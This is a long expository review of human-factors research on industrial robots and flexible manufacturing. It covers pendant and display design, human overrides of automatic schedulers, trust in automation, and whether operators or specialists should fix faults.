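Besides moving the robot, an operator needs to know why it has stopped. The manuals in Parsons and Mavor's survey listed between 42 and 745 messages, depending on the manufacturer. In the longest list, 477 were warnings, 128 ended the program, 97 were fatal errors that required a restart, and 27 paused the program but allowed recovery. The others canceled a movement or helped with debugging. An operator is unlikely to remember 745 messages, so they depend heavily on what the robot displays alongside each message's code.

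The pendant often displayed very little. Some pendants had no room for error messages, which appeared on the terminal or controller panel outside the fence. One manufacturer displayed codes and supplied a printed sheet that explained them. Others let the user call up the last 10 or 30 errors, which could help someone who arrived after a stop work out what had happened. A few designs also prevented mistakes. On one pendant, a person had to press two keys together to record or delete a position, so one accidental keypress could not erase the location of a hole.

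Recovery from errors received less attention. One pendant had a button that cleared the error. Another maker instructed operators to correct the cause and press reset, which is not much help to an operator who does not know the cause. Parsons and Mavor concluded that manufacturers generally neglected to help people recover, although office software already routinely offered such help.

Parsons and Mavor listed 20 design questions that needed more investigation, including how quickly and accurately people program with different designs, how close their eyes have to be to align a part, how much time they lose switching between the pendant and the terminal, and how menus should be arranged. They also proposed mounting a camera on the robot's wrist so that the programmer could align the gripper from a screen outside the fence. They had found only a passing mention of this idea in the literature,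 even though robots already carried cameras for machine vision.

Manufacturers often described their products as user-friendly, but almost none had measured whether they were. *Designing the User-Friendly Robot* (Shulman and Olex, 1985) describes the only published project Parsons and Mavor knew of that had explicitly applied human factors engineering to an industrial robot's equipment and software. One finding was that the status lights on a controller panel were hard to see from a distance, which forces an operator with several machines to walk over to each one. A simple check would have revealed the problem, which illustrates how little testing the industry had done.

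### Menus and the cost of finding information

An operator who supervises a whole system works mainly from a screen that covers many machines. These screens usually arrange their pages in the kind of hierarchy that Bereiter and Miller suspected of making faults harder to trace. Some pendants also had menus up to five levels deep, on displays that showed a few lines of text.

A 1985 experiment on supervising a flexible manufacturing system compared four depths of menu hierarchy and two database sizes, and varied how far apart the needed items were. People took longer and made more errors as the hierarchy became deeper. The researchers concluded that presenting information in parallel was better, and that searching back and forth through menus was especially harmful when people had to consider several items together.

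The fewer readings a screen shows at once, the less likely it is to show two that a person needs together. If an assembly cell has 64 readings, two chosen at random are on the same page 24% of the time when each page shows 16, and 5% of the time when each shows four. Designers can improve these odds by grouping readings according to the decisions people make. A page about a shortage of screws, for instance, could show readings from the feeder, the supply bin and the next station, even though they belong to different machines.

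The result should apply fairly well to the screen of a large assembly cell, where an operator also has to compare readings from several machines. It matters less at a single robot, where the operator can often look at the feeder instead of searching for its page. It doesn't mean a plant should put everything on one screen, because a crowded page also takes time to search.

### Displays that help and displays that do not

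William Rouse warned in his 1988 chapter for the National Research Council that computer displays alone do not necessarily improve operators' performance. Two research programs on displays for flexible manufacturing, including Joseph Sharit's work on graphics, had found smaller and subtler effects than expected. Rouse concluded that such displays could even make performance worse unless operators had extra help using the information. In one injection-molding plant, color graphics and keyboards had turned a relatively easy job into a difficult one. The available data were few and varied widely, so they did not prove that screens usually make performance worse.

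A display can fail by showing what the sensors measure instead of what the operator needs to know to make a decision. Suppose one feeder holds 90 screws and the line uses ten a minute, while another holds 60 washers and the line uses five a minute. An operator who sees only the counts may refill the washers first, even though the screws will run out in 9 minutes and the washers in 12. Two bars showing the minutes remaining would make it obvious which feeder to refill first, whereas a colorful picture of two feeders labeled "90" and "60" would be no better than a list.

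In *Effectiveness of direct manipulation interaction in the supervisory control of FMS part movement* (1989), Benson, Govindaraj and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared two interfaces to a simulated flexible manufacturing system. One used conventional text and numbers, and the other used graphics and direct manipulation. In direct manipulation, people act on pictures of objects on the screen instead of typing commands, for example by dragging a part to another place in a queue. People who used the graphical interface performed significantly better on three of five measures. The journal article *Effectiveness of direct manipulation interaction in the supervisory control of flexible manufacturing* (1992) reports the same comparison and result, so it is not independent confirmation.

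The Georgia Tech interfaces differed in both what people saw and how they gave commands, so the comparison could not separate the two effects. A more recent experiment separated them by using four interfaces to a simulation that Georgia Tech researchers had originally developed. Two had graphical displays and two had text and numbers. In each pair, one interface took commands by direct manipulation and the other through the keyboard. Six graduate students ran simulated ten-hour shifts, deciding which parts to process early, how much work to keep in progress and which operation each machine should perform.

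Direct manipulation mainly improved how people gave commands, including how long each command took. Graphics mainly improved production, such as how closely output matched the day's targets. The interface with both was the best overall. All 36 significant differences in production results between interfaces with and without graphics favored graphics. These were overlapping measures of the same six people, so the evidence is much weaker than 36 separate findings. But the result fits Rouse's warning, because the researchers had designed the graphics around the decisions the operator had to make.

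The students also had about 24 hours of practice, and they supervised scheduling rather than clearing jams. An operator on Boothroyd's line, who mostly pulls out bad screws, would gain much less from a better scheduling display. The results apply more to an assembly cell that makes many styles, where someone must choose the next product when a part runs short.

### Pendants and hand guiding today

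Many factory screens still look like the poorer interfaces in these experiments. The researchers who tested the four interfaces also contacted a modern, profitable factory and found that it used mostly text and numbers, with keyboard entry and separate displays for individual sensors. They stressed that this was only one example, but it suggests that factories can take decades to apply laboratory findings, if they apply them at all.

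The pendant is also still in use. A presentation by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it as a robot's principal interface, where people find the arm's position, its place in the program, its error codes and its maintenance schedule. Designers therefore still have to decide how to fit information for programming, troubleshooting and maintenance on one hand-held device. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets the same speed limit for working beside a moving arm as American, British and Japanese guidelines did in the 1980s.

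Many collaborative robots let a person take hold of the arm and guide it by hand instead, as small assembly robots did in the 1980s. The person does not have to choose a frame or button, which removes most of the confusion about which way the arm will move. The recording does not show which parts of the movement matter, so someone has to edit it if the person hesitates above a hole or goes around a toolbox that is only there temporarily. Guiding the arm also does not specify how long the robot should wait for a late part, or what it should do if the gripper comes up empty.

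In *Designing User-Centric Programming Aids for Kinesthetic Teaching of Collaborative Robots*, Ajaykumar, Stiber and Huang studied users and designed aids for people who teach robots by hand. Operators on the factory floor need similar help with robots that learn from demonstrations, such as those in *Recova*. An operator who shows a robot how to recover from a jam needs some way to check what it has learned before it tries the recovery alone.

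## When operators override the automatic controller

An operator may want to change what the computer has decided even when every machine is working. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed taking manual control and reprogramming the machine, as well as emergencies, as reasons for a supervisor to intervene. In a flexible manufacturing system (FMS), operators have the most room to disagree with the schedule, which sets the order in which parts go to each machine. A robot that makes one product all day needs hardly any scheduling, but a line like Westinghouse's, planned for 450 style configurations, needs a lot.

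### Moving an urgent job forward

A computer can schedule work with a dispatching rule, a simple formula that picks the next job whenever a machine becomes free. One common rule picks the job that takes the least time. In the invented example below, four batches of motors are waiting for the same robot. All times are in minutes.

| Batch | Work needed | Due | Finished, shortest job first | Finished, D moved to the front |
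|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 150 | 50 | 110 |
| C | 40 | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 150 | 60 |

The rule schedules batch D last because it takes longest, and D finishes 80 minutes late. If a supervisor moves D to the front, every batch finishes on time, but the average batch finishes after 100 minutes instead of 77.5, so the plant holds about 2.7 unfinished batches at a time instead of 2.1.

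The supervisor did better than this rule, but another simple rule, earliest due date first, would have produced the same order. A computer could also try all 24 possible orders and find that D, A, B, C has the least waiting of any order in which nothing is late.

As the number of batches grows, it soon becomes impossible to try every sequence. Twenty batches can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a flexible manufacturing system (FMS) also has several machines, shared transport and limited space for waiting parts. Dispatching rules avoid the search by ignoring most of this information, so a person who looks at the whole system may be able to improve on them.

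### People against dispatching rules

In *The effectiveness of supervisory control strategies in scheduling flexible manufacturing systems*, Dunkler, Mitchell and colleagues (1988) at Georgia Tech tested whether human supervision could improve automatic scheduling. They built a real-time simulator, GT-FMS, and configured it with data from a real manufacturing system. People supervised its automatic controller and tried to meet due dates while keeping inventory low. The system did better on both goals with human supervision.

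In the four-batch example, the supervisor met the due dates by accepting more inventory, but the Georgia Tech supervisors improved both inventory and due-date performance. Dunkler and colleagues saw this as strong support for giving people an active part in running automated plants. But the comparison shows only that this particular controller left room for improvement, and a better one might have made the same gains without human intervention.

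Nakamura and Salvendy's experiment, published the same year, has the same limitation. People scheduled a simulated flexible manufacturing system better than general dispatching rules did, but such rules are not designed for any particular plant or set of orders.

*Decision-making in supervisory control of a flexible manufacturing system* (1991) describes a later experiment with GT-FMS that examined how people made their choices. Participants explained each control action, and the researchers mapped the explanations onto Jens Rasmussen's model of decision-making. Participants relied on detailed information about the system's current state, not on its past performance, and they defined their goals inconsistently.

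Inconsistent goals can undo the benefit of good decisions. A supervisor might move a batch forward in the morning to avoid lateness, then hold back a similar batch in the afternoon to reduce inventory. That makes sense if the plant's priorities have changed, but otherwise the two decisions work against each other. Supervisors who seldom look at past performance are also unlikely to learn whether their changes helped.

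### A busier system or an extra goal

In *Human Supervisory Control of a Flexible Manufacturing System*, Sharit compared two ways of making the supervisor's job harder, increasing activity in the system and adding a criterion to optimize. Twelve people at Purdue controlled a simulated system through menus for seven one-hour sessions. They controlled it better when it was busier than when they had the extra criterion. Hwang's experiment at Purdue similarly found that the supervisor's tasks mattered more than the number of machines.

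An extra goal may be harder for the supervisor to handle than an extra batch, because it affects every choice. Suppose batches A and C use the same gripper, and the supervisor must now also limit gripper changes. Running C right after A saves one change, but it raises the average finishing time from 100 to 102.5 minutes, and B finishes exactly when it is due. A fifth batch would add work, but the supervisor could still judge the schedule in the same way.

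Sharit also tested how people performed when the supervisor's interface to the system broke down. They did better with a conservative strategy, seeking less information and taking less control. This is a warning for plants, where operators may feel the most pressure to act when a frozen screen or failed sensor has left them knowing little about the state of the machines.

Sharit's graphics generally helped little, unlike the direct-manipulation displays that Georgia Tech tested later. How useful Sharit's graphics were compared with text also depended on whether people were optimizing well-defined or more general criteria. All of these results come from beginners, since seven hours of practice is less than one factory shift.

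### Would people beat a better scheduler?

These experiments give little reason to expect people to outperform a present-day scheduler with the same data and goal. In 1988, people had to beat rules that took little account of later events. A modern optimizer can compare more schedules in a second than a supervisor could consider in a shift, and it scores each schedule against all its goals, whereas a supervisor pursuing one goal may forget another.

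An optimized schedule can still fail on the shop floor. Suppose the part at station 1 must go to station 2 next, the part at station 2 must go to station 1, and there is nowhere to put either in the meantime. Engineers call this a deadlock, and neither part can move until a person lifts one out. Fahmy (2009), in *A hierarchical control system for scheduling and supervising flexible manufacturing cells*, blamed such failures on earlier research that had treated scheduling and machine control as separate problems, producing optimized schedules that were prone to deadlock and that an automated cell could not carry out. Fahmy's remedy was a program in which one level optimizes the flow of parts and can revise the schedule, and a lower level carries out its decisions. The ability to spot deadlocks therefore gives people only a temporary advantage over the automatic controller.

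People have a more lasting advantage when they have information that the computer lacks. Suppose the computer's records give batch D a due date of 240 minutes, but the customer has just phoned to ask for it in 70. Running the shortest job first would meet every recorded due date and keep inventory lowest. Even a perfect optimizer would choose that order and deliver D 80 minutes later than the customer asked.

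The supervisor could fix this by moving D forward, but that would change only one decision. It would be better to enter the new date and let the computer reschedule everything, which would improve all the decisions that depend on that date. Overriding is more useful for knowledge that is hard to enter, such as a suspicion that the screws in one delivery will jam.

### Trust and self-confidence

Operators do not always override the automatic controller when they have good reason to, and they sometimes override it without one. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied what makes people switch between automatic and manual control. They concentrated on trust, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

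Their experiments used a simulated milk pasteurization plant, in which a pump moved raw milk from a vat through a heater. In a version that Jieun Lee later rebuilt for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), milk between 70°C and 85°C counted as pasteurized. Cooler milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. The operator adjusted the heating by hand but could either set the pump's speed or leave it to an automatic controller. The aim was to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

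In an experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996, six male engineering students ran this plant. The pump sometimes responded inaccurately, and its display sometimes showed the wrong speed. The students rated their trust in the pump on questionnaires. They used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the pump, the less they monitored it, which is sensible if the pump is reliable but complacent if it is not.

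In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reported four experiments with a version of the plant that had three automatic controllers. Faults changed operators' trust gradually, over several trials. Their choice between manual and automatic control depended on both their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. They tended to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust.

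A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias toward one mode accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. These percentages describe the fit of the whole model, not the contribution of trust alone. Models of this type also use earlier behavior to predict later behavior, so part of the fit may reflect people's tendency to keep using the controllers as much as they had before.

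Operators who compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves make good decisions only if both are accurate. Suppose a controller makes the right choice 90% of the time and an operator 75% of the time, but the operator believes the controller is right 70% of the time and that they are right 80% of the time. The operator takes over and makes 25 mistakes in 100 decisions, when the controller would have made 10. Showing the operator the controller's record would help, because 90% is higher than the 80% they expect of themselves. Showing them only their own record would not, because 75% is still higher than the 70% they expect of the controller.

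Operators may also be slower to give up manual control than to take it. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort cannot explain this. A plant that relies on operators to return control to the automation may therefore need to prompt them.

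### How well trust predicts what people do

Later research found a much weaker link between trust and use. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, combined correlations from earlier studies and obtained an average of 0.15, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. An average of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in whether people use automation or follow its advice.

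The highest correlation, 0.71, came from Muir and Moray's experiment, which also produced a correlation of −0.16. If the 0.71 was calculated from one pair of values for each of six people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the estimate is almost useless.

Patton's low average is compatible with John Lee's model. The average measures whether people who trust a system more also use it more, while Lee's model describes the same operators over time. Two operators could both switch to manual control whenever their trust falls, even if the more trusting one always does more work by hand because they enjoy it.

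Patton also ran three experiments, one with a simulated warehouse and two in which people had to detect hostile ships. People used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence, as in the pasteurization plant. In the first ship experiment, task difficulty made a difference only between the easiest and hardest levels. In the second, how heavy people felt their workload was also influenced whether they used the automation.

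Jieun Lee repeated the pasteurization experiment twice with Japanese students. Muir and Moray's operators had left the pump in automatic mode 12% of the time, while the students did so 64% and 27% of the time in the two replications. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but the samples are too small to establish this. In the first replication, three of the nine people whose results counted used only manual control and three used only automatic, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the average considerably.

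Trust correlated moderately with automatic running in the first replication (0.31) but not in the second (0.09). The second replication also compared trust with self-confidence in 90 cases, nine from each of ten people.

| Operator's ratings | Cases | Time in automatic mode | Manual pump adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust higher | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Self-confidence higher | 49 | 25% | 45 |
| Both equal | 8 | 18% | 22 |

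People who were more confident in themselves than in the pump made more than twice as many manual adjustments. But they spent only six percentage points less time in automatic mode, and those who were equally confident in both used it least. The balance between trust and self-confidence seems to influence people's choices, but not consistently enough for a designer to predict them. Lee and See likewise conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, since people may also lack the time to engage a controller or decide it isn't worth the effort.

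FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work as failed. The results differed mainly on how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that the best early predictor of trust was an operator's faith in how the pump would cope in the future, whereas in the first replication the best predictor throughout was whether the operator could count on the pump to do its job. The failed replication therefore provides little evidence about whether trust affects overriding.

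The replications also suggest that people may distrust a machine for the wrong reason. In both, random errors in the display reduced overall trust, but errors in the pump had no clear effect. Yet scores were lowest when the pump consistently ran 10% too fast. In an assembly cell, an operator might reject a good schedule because a parts counter jumps around, and accept a poor one because the display is steady.

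### From milk to manufacturing

Pasteurization is a continuous process in which an operator can turn up the pump and soon see the milk level change. In *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems*, Moray, Hiskes and colleagues extended the research to simulated discrete manufacturing, where machines make separate items. They noted that operators in discrete manufacturing intervene to improve productivity as well as to deal with emergencies. However, their quantitative model described continuous process control, and their manufacturing data were preliminary.

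The National Science Foundation gave the University of Illinois just under $100,000 for work on manufacturing from July 1992 to the end of 1995. The researchers planned to let people try different ways of intervening in a simulation and find out when to take control and when to give it back. They also planned to compare a system with one central controller to one in which control was spread among all the machines and the person was one participant among many. A supervisor who overrides a central controller to move a batch forward gives one instruction. If control is distributed, each machine might respond to the change separately, which would make the result harder to predict.

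In later studies that Lee and See cite, trust also seemed important in discrete manufacturing, and both trust and self-confidence mattered in machining and in controlling a remotely operated robot. The same comparison between trust and self-confidence therefore likely affects overrides in robotic assembly, but these studies don't establish how strongly, especially because scheduling gives operators much poorer feedback than a pump does. A supervisor who moves a batch forward and sees it finish on time does not learn whether it would have done so anyway. Every unnecessary override can therefore look like a success, and the supervisor may become more self-confident without becoming more skilled.

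The participants also had far less at stake than factory workers, since they could not lose a customer or a job by spoiling simulated milk. In a factory, managers may blame an operator for an override that goes wrong but not for following the computer, which would discourage even justified overrides. But operators whose pay depends on output may intervene more readily than students do.

Lee and See caution that laboratory findings may not carry over to the workplace, because some judgments of trust grow out of long experience with a system and the people and procedures around it. They quote a process operator, interviewed by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the color of its fire and felt uncomfortable away from them. Someone like that may know things the controller's sensors miss and may be right to overrule it. But Zuboff also found paper-mill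 operators who rejected automatic controllers, and experience can make people attached to manual methods that no longer work best.

A factory could find out which kind of override it has by recording each one with the operator's reason, then simulating the computer's original schedule and comparing it with what happened. In the four-batch example, the comparison would show that moving D forward prevented 80 minutes of lateness and added 22.5 minutes to the average finishing time. A fair comparison would require the simulation to include what the operator knew, such as the customer's phone call.

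## Who is allowed to fix the fault

An operator who knows what is wrong with a machine may not be allowed to repair it. In many plants of the 1980s, operators ran and watched the machines but had to call a specialist when something failed. In others, operators dealt with most faults themselves. The same machine can run under either arrangement, so managers decide this as much as designers do.

### A plant's first robot

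*The Human Side of Robotics* (Argote, Goodman and Schkade, 1983) studied a factory before and after it installed its first robot. The plant forged and machined metal alloys and had about 1,000 workers and no union. The robot loaded and unloaded two milling machines but did no assembly. In 1981 the researchers interviewed 37 production workers in the robot's department about two and a half months before it began operating, and 25 of them again about two and a half months after. Only three people, one on each shift, operated the robot.

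Before the robot arrived, an operator picked up a piece of metal, clamped it in the first milling machine, started the cut, unclamped the piece a minute or two later and moved it to the second machine. The robot took over this handling. The operator now set up all three machines, programmed the robot and walked around checking that everything was running. "Now it's mainly watching," one said. The operators said the job required more skill than before, because they had to learn to program and run the robot.

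All three had volunteered, and they were about as satisfied with most aspects of the job as before. They agreed that the robot had eliminated heavy and tiring work, but they felt more stress. They were responsible for keeping a new and expensive machine running, and they compared themselves with a robot that loaded the mills faster than they could and worked without a lunch break. One found watching the robot more boring than handling the parts, and said the new job would have been duller than the old one without the manual set-up work.

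The operators also talked less with other workers. They still worked alongside the same people, but the job took so much concentration that one described himself as isolated. They had more contact with engineers and maintenance staff, who were eager to get the first robot working. Argote and colleagues expected more conflict if those specialists had to divide their time among many robots.

The rest of the department became less optimistic about accidents. Before the robot arrived, 11% of workers (about four people) thought it would make accidents more likely. Afterward, 29% (about seven) thought it had. The share who thought it made accidents less likely fell from 41% (about 15) to 21% (about five). These are opinions, and the researchers did not collect the plant's records of injuries, output or downtime. The report's abstract lists increased downtime as a disadvantage of the robot, but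 most workers in the second round of interviews thought the robot had little effect on downtime.

Supervising a robot that loads milling machines is similar to supervising one that assembles motors, since in both jobs the operator watches and sets up the machinery instead of handling parts. Jams are more common in assembly, so an assembly operator would probably have less time to be bored. Novelty may also have caused some of the stress, and two and a half months is too short to rule that out.

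The workers said they had no influence on whether the company installed the robot, where it was placed or who would run it. The company had also trained only one operator for each shift, so production suffered when one was absent. Argote and colleagues recommended training backup operators, which would protect production and give more people some variety in their work.

### Specialist control and operator control

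Toby Wall led the Sheffield psychologists who studied this choice in factories. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (1990), Wall, Corbett and colleagues distinguished two designs for an operator's job. Under specialist control, which was more common, the operator runs and monitors the machine, and specialists such as engineers handle its operating problems. Under operator control, the operator handles most of those problems directly.

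Suppose a robot starts missing a hole because a fixture has moved slightly. Under specialist control, the operator stops the line, reports the problem and waits for a specialist. Under operator control, the operator checks the fixture, tightens it or reteaches the position, and restarts the line. Specialists still handle failed motors and faults that the operator cannot explain.

The Sheffield researchers compared specialist control with operator control during a redesign of jobs on computer-controlled assembly machines, so their study is unusually relevant to robotic assembly. Downtime fell after the switch to operator control, especially on "high-variance" systems, where operating problems are more frequent and less predictable. The operators also reported more satisfaction with the work itself and less work pressure.

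Part of the difference between systems comes from how often the machines stop, because operator control saves more time when there are more stops to shorten. Suppose it cuts the average stop from ten minutes to five. A machine that stops after every 30 minutes of running is then down 14% of the time instead of 25%, while one that stops after every eight hours of running is down 1% instead of 2%.

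### Shorter stops and fewer stops

In 1991, Paul Jackson and Toby Wall used the number and length of stops to compare two explanations of why operator control helps. They took data from an earlier study in which operators of computer-controlled machines had learned basic maintenance and fault correction.

The logistical explanation is that operators save time because they do not have to wait for a specialist, so stops should be shorter but no less common. If the skill-based explanation is right, operators use what they know, and what they learn from repairs, to prevent faults, so there should be fewer stops. The data fit the skill-based explanation better. Because this was a new analysis of old data, it helps to explain the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

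The invented example in the table shows how each explanation would appear in a plant's records for an eight-hour shift.

| | Running time between stops | Length of each stop | Stops per shift | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator waits for a specialist | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 | 25% |
| The operator responds at once | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 13.7 | 14% |
| The operator also prevents a third of the faults | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 9.6 | 10% |

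The second row has more stops per shift, even though the machine is no less reliable, because the machine runs for more of the shift. A researcher who wants to tell whether faults are being prevented should therefore count stops per hour of running.

The Sheffield group later followed both effects over time on a robotics line. Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) called their research "a serendipitous field study" in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*. The plant had introduced a new payment system, which led operators to take more responsibility for managing faults. The researchers had data on 101 shifts before the change and 127 after it.

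The line ran for a growing share of the time. At first this was because stops got shorter, which the researchers attributed to operators responding faster. Later, preventing faults increased the running time further. If the line worked two shifts a day, five days a week, the operators would have learned to prevent faults within about three months, the time covered by the 127 shifts.

An operator with permission to clear a jam can do so on the first day, but learning that the same feeder jams whenever its track gets dirty takes repeated experience. Under specialist control, the operator may never find out how the engineer fixed it. After making the repair several times, the operator can start cleaning the track before the feeder jams.

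The two measures can still mislead. If operators prevent mainly the easy faults, the average stop gets longer even though nobody is working more slowly. Suppose 90 stops take two minutes each and ten take 20 minutes, an average of 3.8 minutes. If operators prevent half of the short ones, the average rises to 5.3 minutes while total downtime falls by almost a quarter. Operators who start clearing their own jams may also stop reporting the shortest ones, and the missing reports would look like prevention.

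### Authority, pay or practice

Wall and his colleagues compared the robotics line before and after the new arrangement, and did not randomly assign lines or operators to it. Better parts, an easier product or an engineer's improvements could therefore have contributed to the improvement in performance. If the line was already getting better during the first 101 shifts, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. The 228 shifts show how performance varied from day to day, but they all come from one line and largely the same people.

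The new payment system is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains, because it was introduced together with the operators' new responsibility. Operators who expect to earn more when the line is running have a reason to clear jams quickly, whatever their official duties. Pay less easily explains the delayed gain from prevention, because operators also had to know how to prevent faults, although pay could have given them a reason to learn. The order of the gains supports the idea that operators learned on the job, but it cannot show whether they would have learned without the new pay. A company with enough similar lines could test this by introducing only the new pay on some lines, only the new authority on others, both on a third group and neither on a fourth.

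The 1990 study provides stronger evidence on this point because it examined a deliberate redesign of operators' jobs. Together, the two studies make it likely that operator control reduced downtime in these settings, but they do not establish how much it would reduce downtime at another plant.

A later case shows that giving operators authority to fix faults may not be enough to improve performance. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (Leach, Jackson and Wall, 2001) describes a British workplace where operators of complex technology had been given more responsibility for faults, but performance had not risen as expected. The operators seemed to lack suitable feedback, so the researchers arranged for them to receive specific, timely information about faults they could have corrected themselves. On an assembly line, this might be a daily list showing that one feeder caused 14 calls to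 engineers and that 11 of them only required cleaning the track.

After the feedback began, operators called engineers less often, and the number of calls kept falling. The machines also spent more time in use, so the operators were probably not just leaving faults unrepaired. Leach and colleagues found no change in motivation, but the operators reported sharing more knowledge and being less likely to make expensive mistakes. Their well-being did not suffer. These results fit the learning explanation for the robotics line better than one based on effort alone.

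The benefit probably also depends on how often unexpected problems arise. Researchers call this production uncertainty, and it resembles the "variance" in the 1990 study. *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design* (Wright and Cordery, 1999) found that, among operators at a wastewater plant, uncertainty changed the relationship between control over the job and how they felt about it. *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty* (Wall, Cordery and Clegg, 2002) disputed the widespread belief that giving workers more authority improves performance everywhere. An operator whose robot stops twice a year has little to gain from permission to repair it because the repairs are rare and the operator gets too little practice to do them well.

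### When watching becomes stressful

The operators in the 1990 study reported less pressure under operator control, although it gave them more responsibility. Robert Karasek offers a possible explanation in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979). He argued that researchers needed to separate a job's workload from its decision latitude, meaning the skill and authority a person can use in it. Confusing the two could explain why an earlier study had found that time pressure was associated with strain while intellectual demands were not.

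Responsibility for a line can mean that managers complain to the operator when it stops, or that the operator decides how to restart it. Under specialist control, the operator may have the first kind of responsibility without the second. Allowing the operator to clear a jam gives them another task, but they no longer have to wait helplessly for a specialist.

In *Attentional demand and cost responsibility as stressors in shopfloor jobs*, Martin and Wall (1989) found that strain was higher only when a job required a lot of attention and the worker's errors could be very costly. The paper reports two studies from Sheffield. One was a field experiment with operators of computer-based manufacturing equipment, and the other compared employees in a wide range of jobs.

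*Double machine operation and psychological strain* (Martin and Wall, 1989) followed operators of computer-controlled drilling machines as they rotated among running one machine, two machines, and two machines with high responsibility for the products. Running two machines increased strain only when responsibility was high. Since the same people worked in every condition, differences in personality could not explain the result.

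The drilling study did not test high responsibility with one machine, so it cannot show by itself that the combination caused the strain rather than responsibility alone. The broader pair of studies makes responsibility alone a less likely cause, because neither demand was enough by itself in those studies. These results do not show that monitoring is harmless when errors cost little. A person may feel little strain and still miss faults, as in the vigilance experiments.

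In the machine interference model, two jobs are identical if the machines stop equally often and take equally long to clear. Martin and Wall's findings suggest that such jobs can feel very different. An operator might comfortably watch four machines that make cheap plastic switches, yet find two machines stressful if each missed fault ruins an expensive part. The robot operators in Argote's study had the second kind of job, which required constant concentration on costly equipment.

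Wall, Corbett and colleagues, in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, proposed that researchers describe such jobs by their control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production, and social interaction. By that account, Argote's operators faced more cognitive demand and had more responsibility but lost social contact. Jackson, Wall and colleagues, in *New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, developed questionnaire scales that separate control over the timing of work from control over its method, and monitoring demands from problem-solving demands. Answers from two groups of shop-floor employees consistently fitted these distinctions.

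Under specialist control, operators tend to do much monitoring and little problem solving. Operator control adds problem solving and some choice of method, but it does not necessarily reduce the monitoring. If a manager uses the time saved on repairs to assign the operator more machines, the job could become more stressful than it was under specialist control.

### Why some faults need a specialist

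Specialists may be better trained to cut off a robot's power before entering its work area. A plant that lets operators clear faults has to give them the same training. Operators who earn more when the line produces more have another reason to skip a two-minute lockout. Preventing jams reduces the risk because workers have to reach in less often.

Specialists also see rare faults more often. If each operator sees a certain jam once every ten weeks, a specialist who covers ten lines sees it about once a week and is more likely to recognize it. Even the experts in Bereiter and Miller's study had trouble with some faults, so operators are unlikely to learn to deal with all of them in a short course.

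Letting operators change the robot's program can also create new faults, even when each repair is sensible. Suppose the day-shift operator moves a stored position by one millimeter to compensate for a bent gripper finger. The night-shift operator then replaces the finger, and the robot misses the hole by a millimeter. This is less likely if only one engineer may change the program. A plant could also let operators make small corrections if it records each one automatically and keeps an approved copy of the program that anyone can restore.

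These arguments are strongest for a minority of stops. Suppose 80% of faults take two minutes to fix, and the other 20% take a specialist 20 minutes or an operator working alone an hour. Suppose a specialist also needs ten minutes to arrive. The average time lost per stop then depends on the plant's rule about who may fix a fault.

| Rule | Average time lost per stop |
|---|---|
| Call a specialist for every fault | 15.6 minutes |
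| The operator fixes every fault | 13.6 minutes |
| The operator tries for five minutes, then calls a specialist | 8.6 minutes |

The third rule does best because operators do not need to know beforehand which faults are easy. It would remain faster than calling a specialist each time unless operators' failed attempts added at least another 35 minutes to every hard fault. That calculation counts only time. If a failed attempt could injure someone or wreck an expensive robot, the plant should forbid the attempt, even if such harm would be rare.

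The third rule also cuts calls to specialists by 80%, so they would have more time for difficult faults and would probably arrive sooner. This rule is close to what the Sheffield researchers meant by operator control, in which operators handled most but not all problems. The choice between operators and specialists is therefore less sharp in practice than the two labels suggest.

### Did managers remove skill by choice?

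Harley Shaiken, a former machinist who studied automation at MIT, argued in the mid-1980s that managers had chosen to remove skill from shop-floor jobs. In his view, computer-controlled machines did not force companies to move programming and decisions from the shop floor to an office, but managers often did so to depend less on skilled workers and gain more control over production. Harry Braverman had argued more broadly in 1974 that managers used new technology to separate the planning of work from its execution.

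Some writers thought computer technology threatened workers' authority over their jobs, while others thought companies had to give its users more authority to get the full benefit from it, according to Toby Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach in a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004).

After the Second World War, some engineers built machine tools that recorded a skilled machinist's movements while making one part and repeated them to make more. Industry mostly adopted numerical control instead, in which a programmer works out the movements from a drawing. One possible reason is a preference for control from the office. Another is that numerical control could produce complicated aircraft parts that a machinist could not easily make by hand. Early assembly robots kept the recording method, and a person taught them by moving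 the arm. A plant could give that job to the operator or to a programmer, and the teach pendant would work equally well for both.

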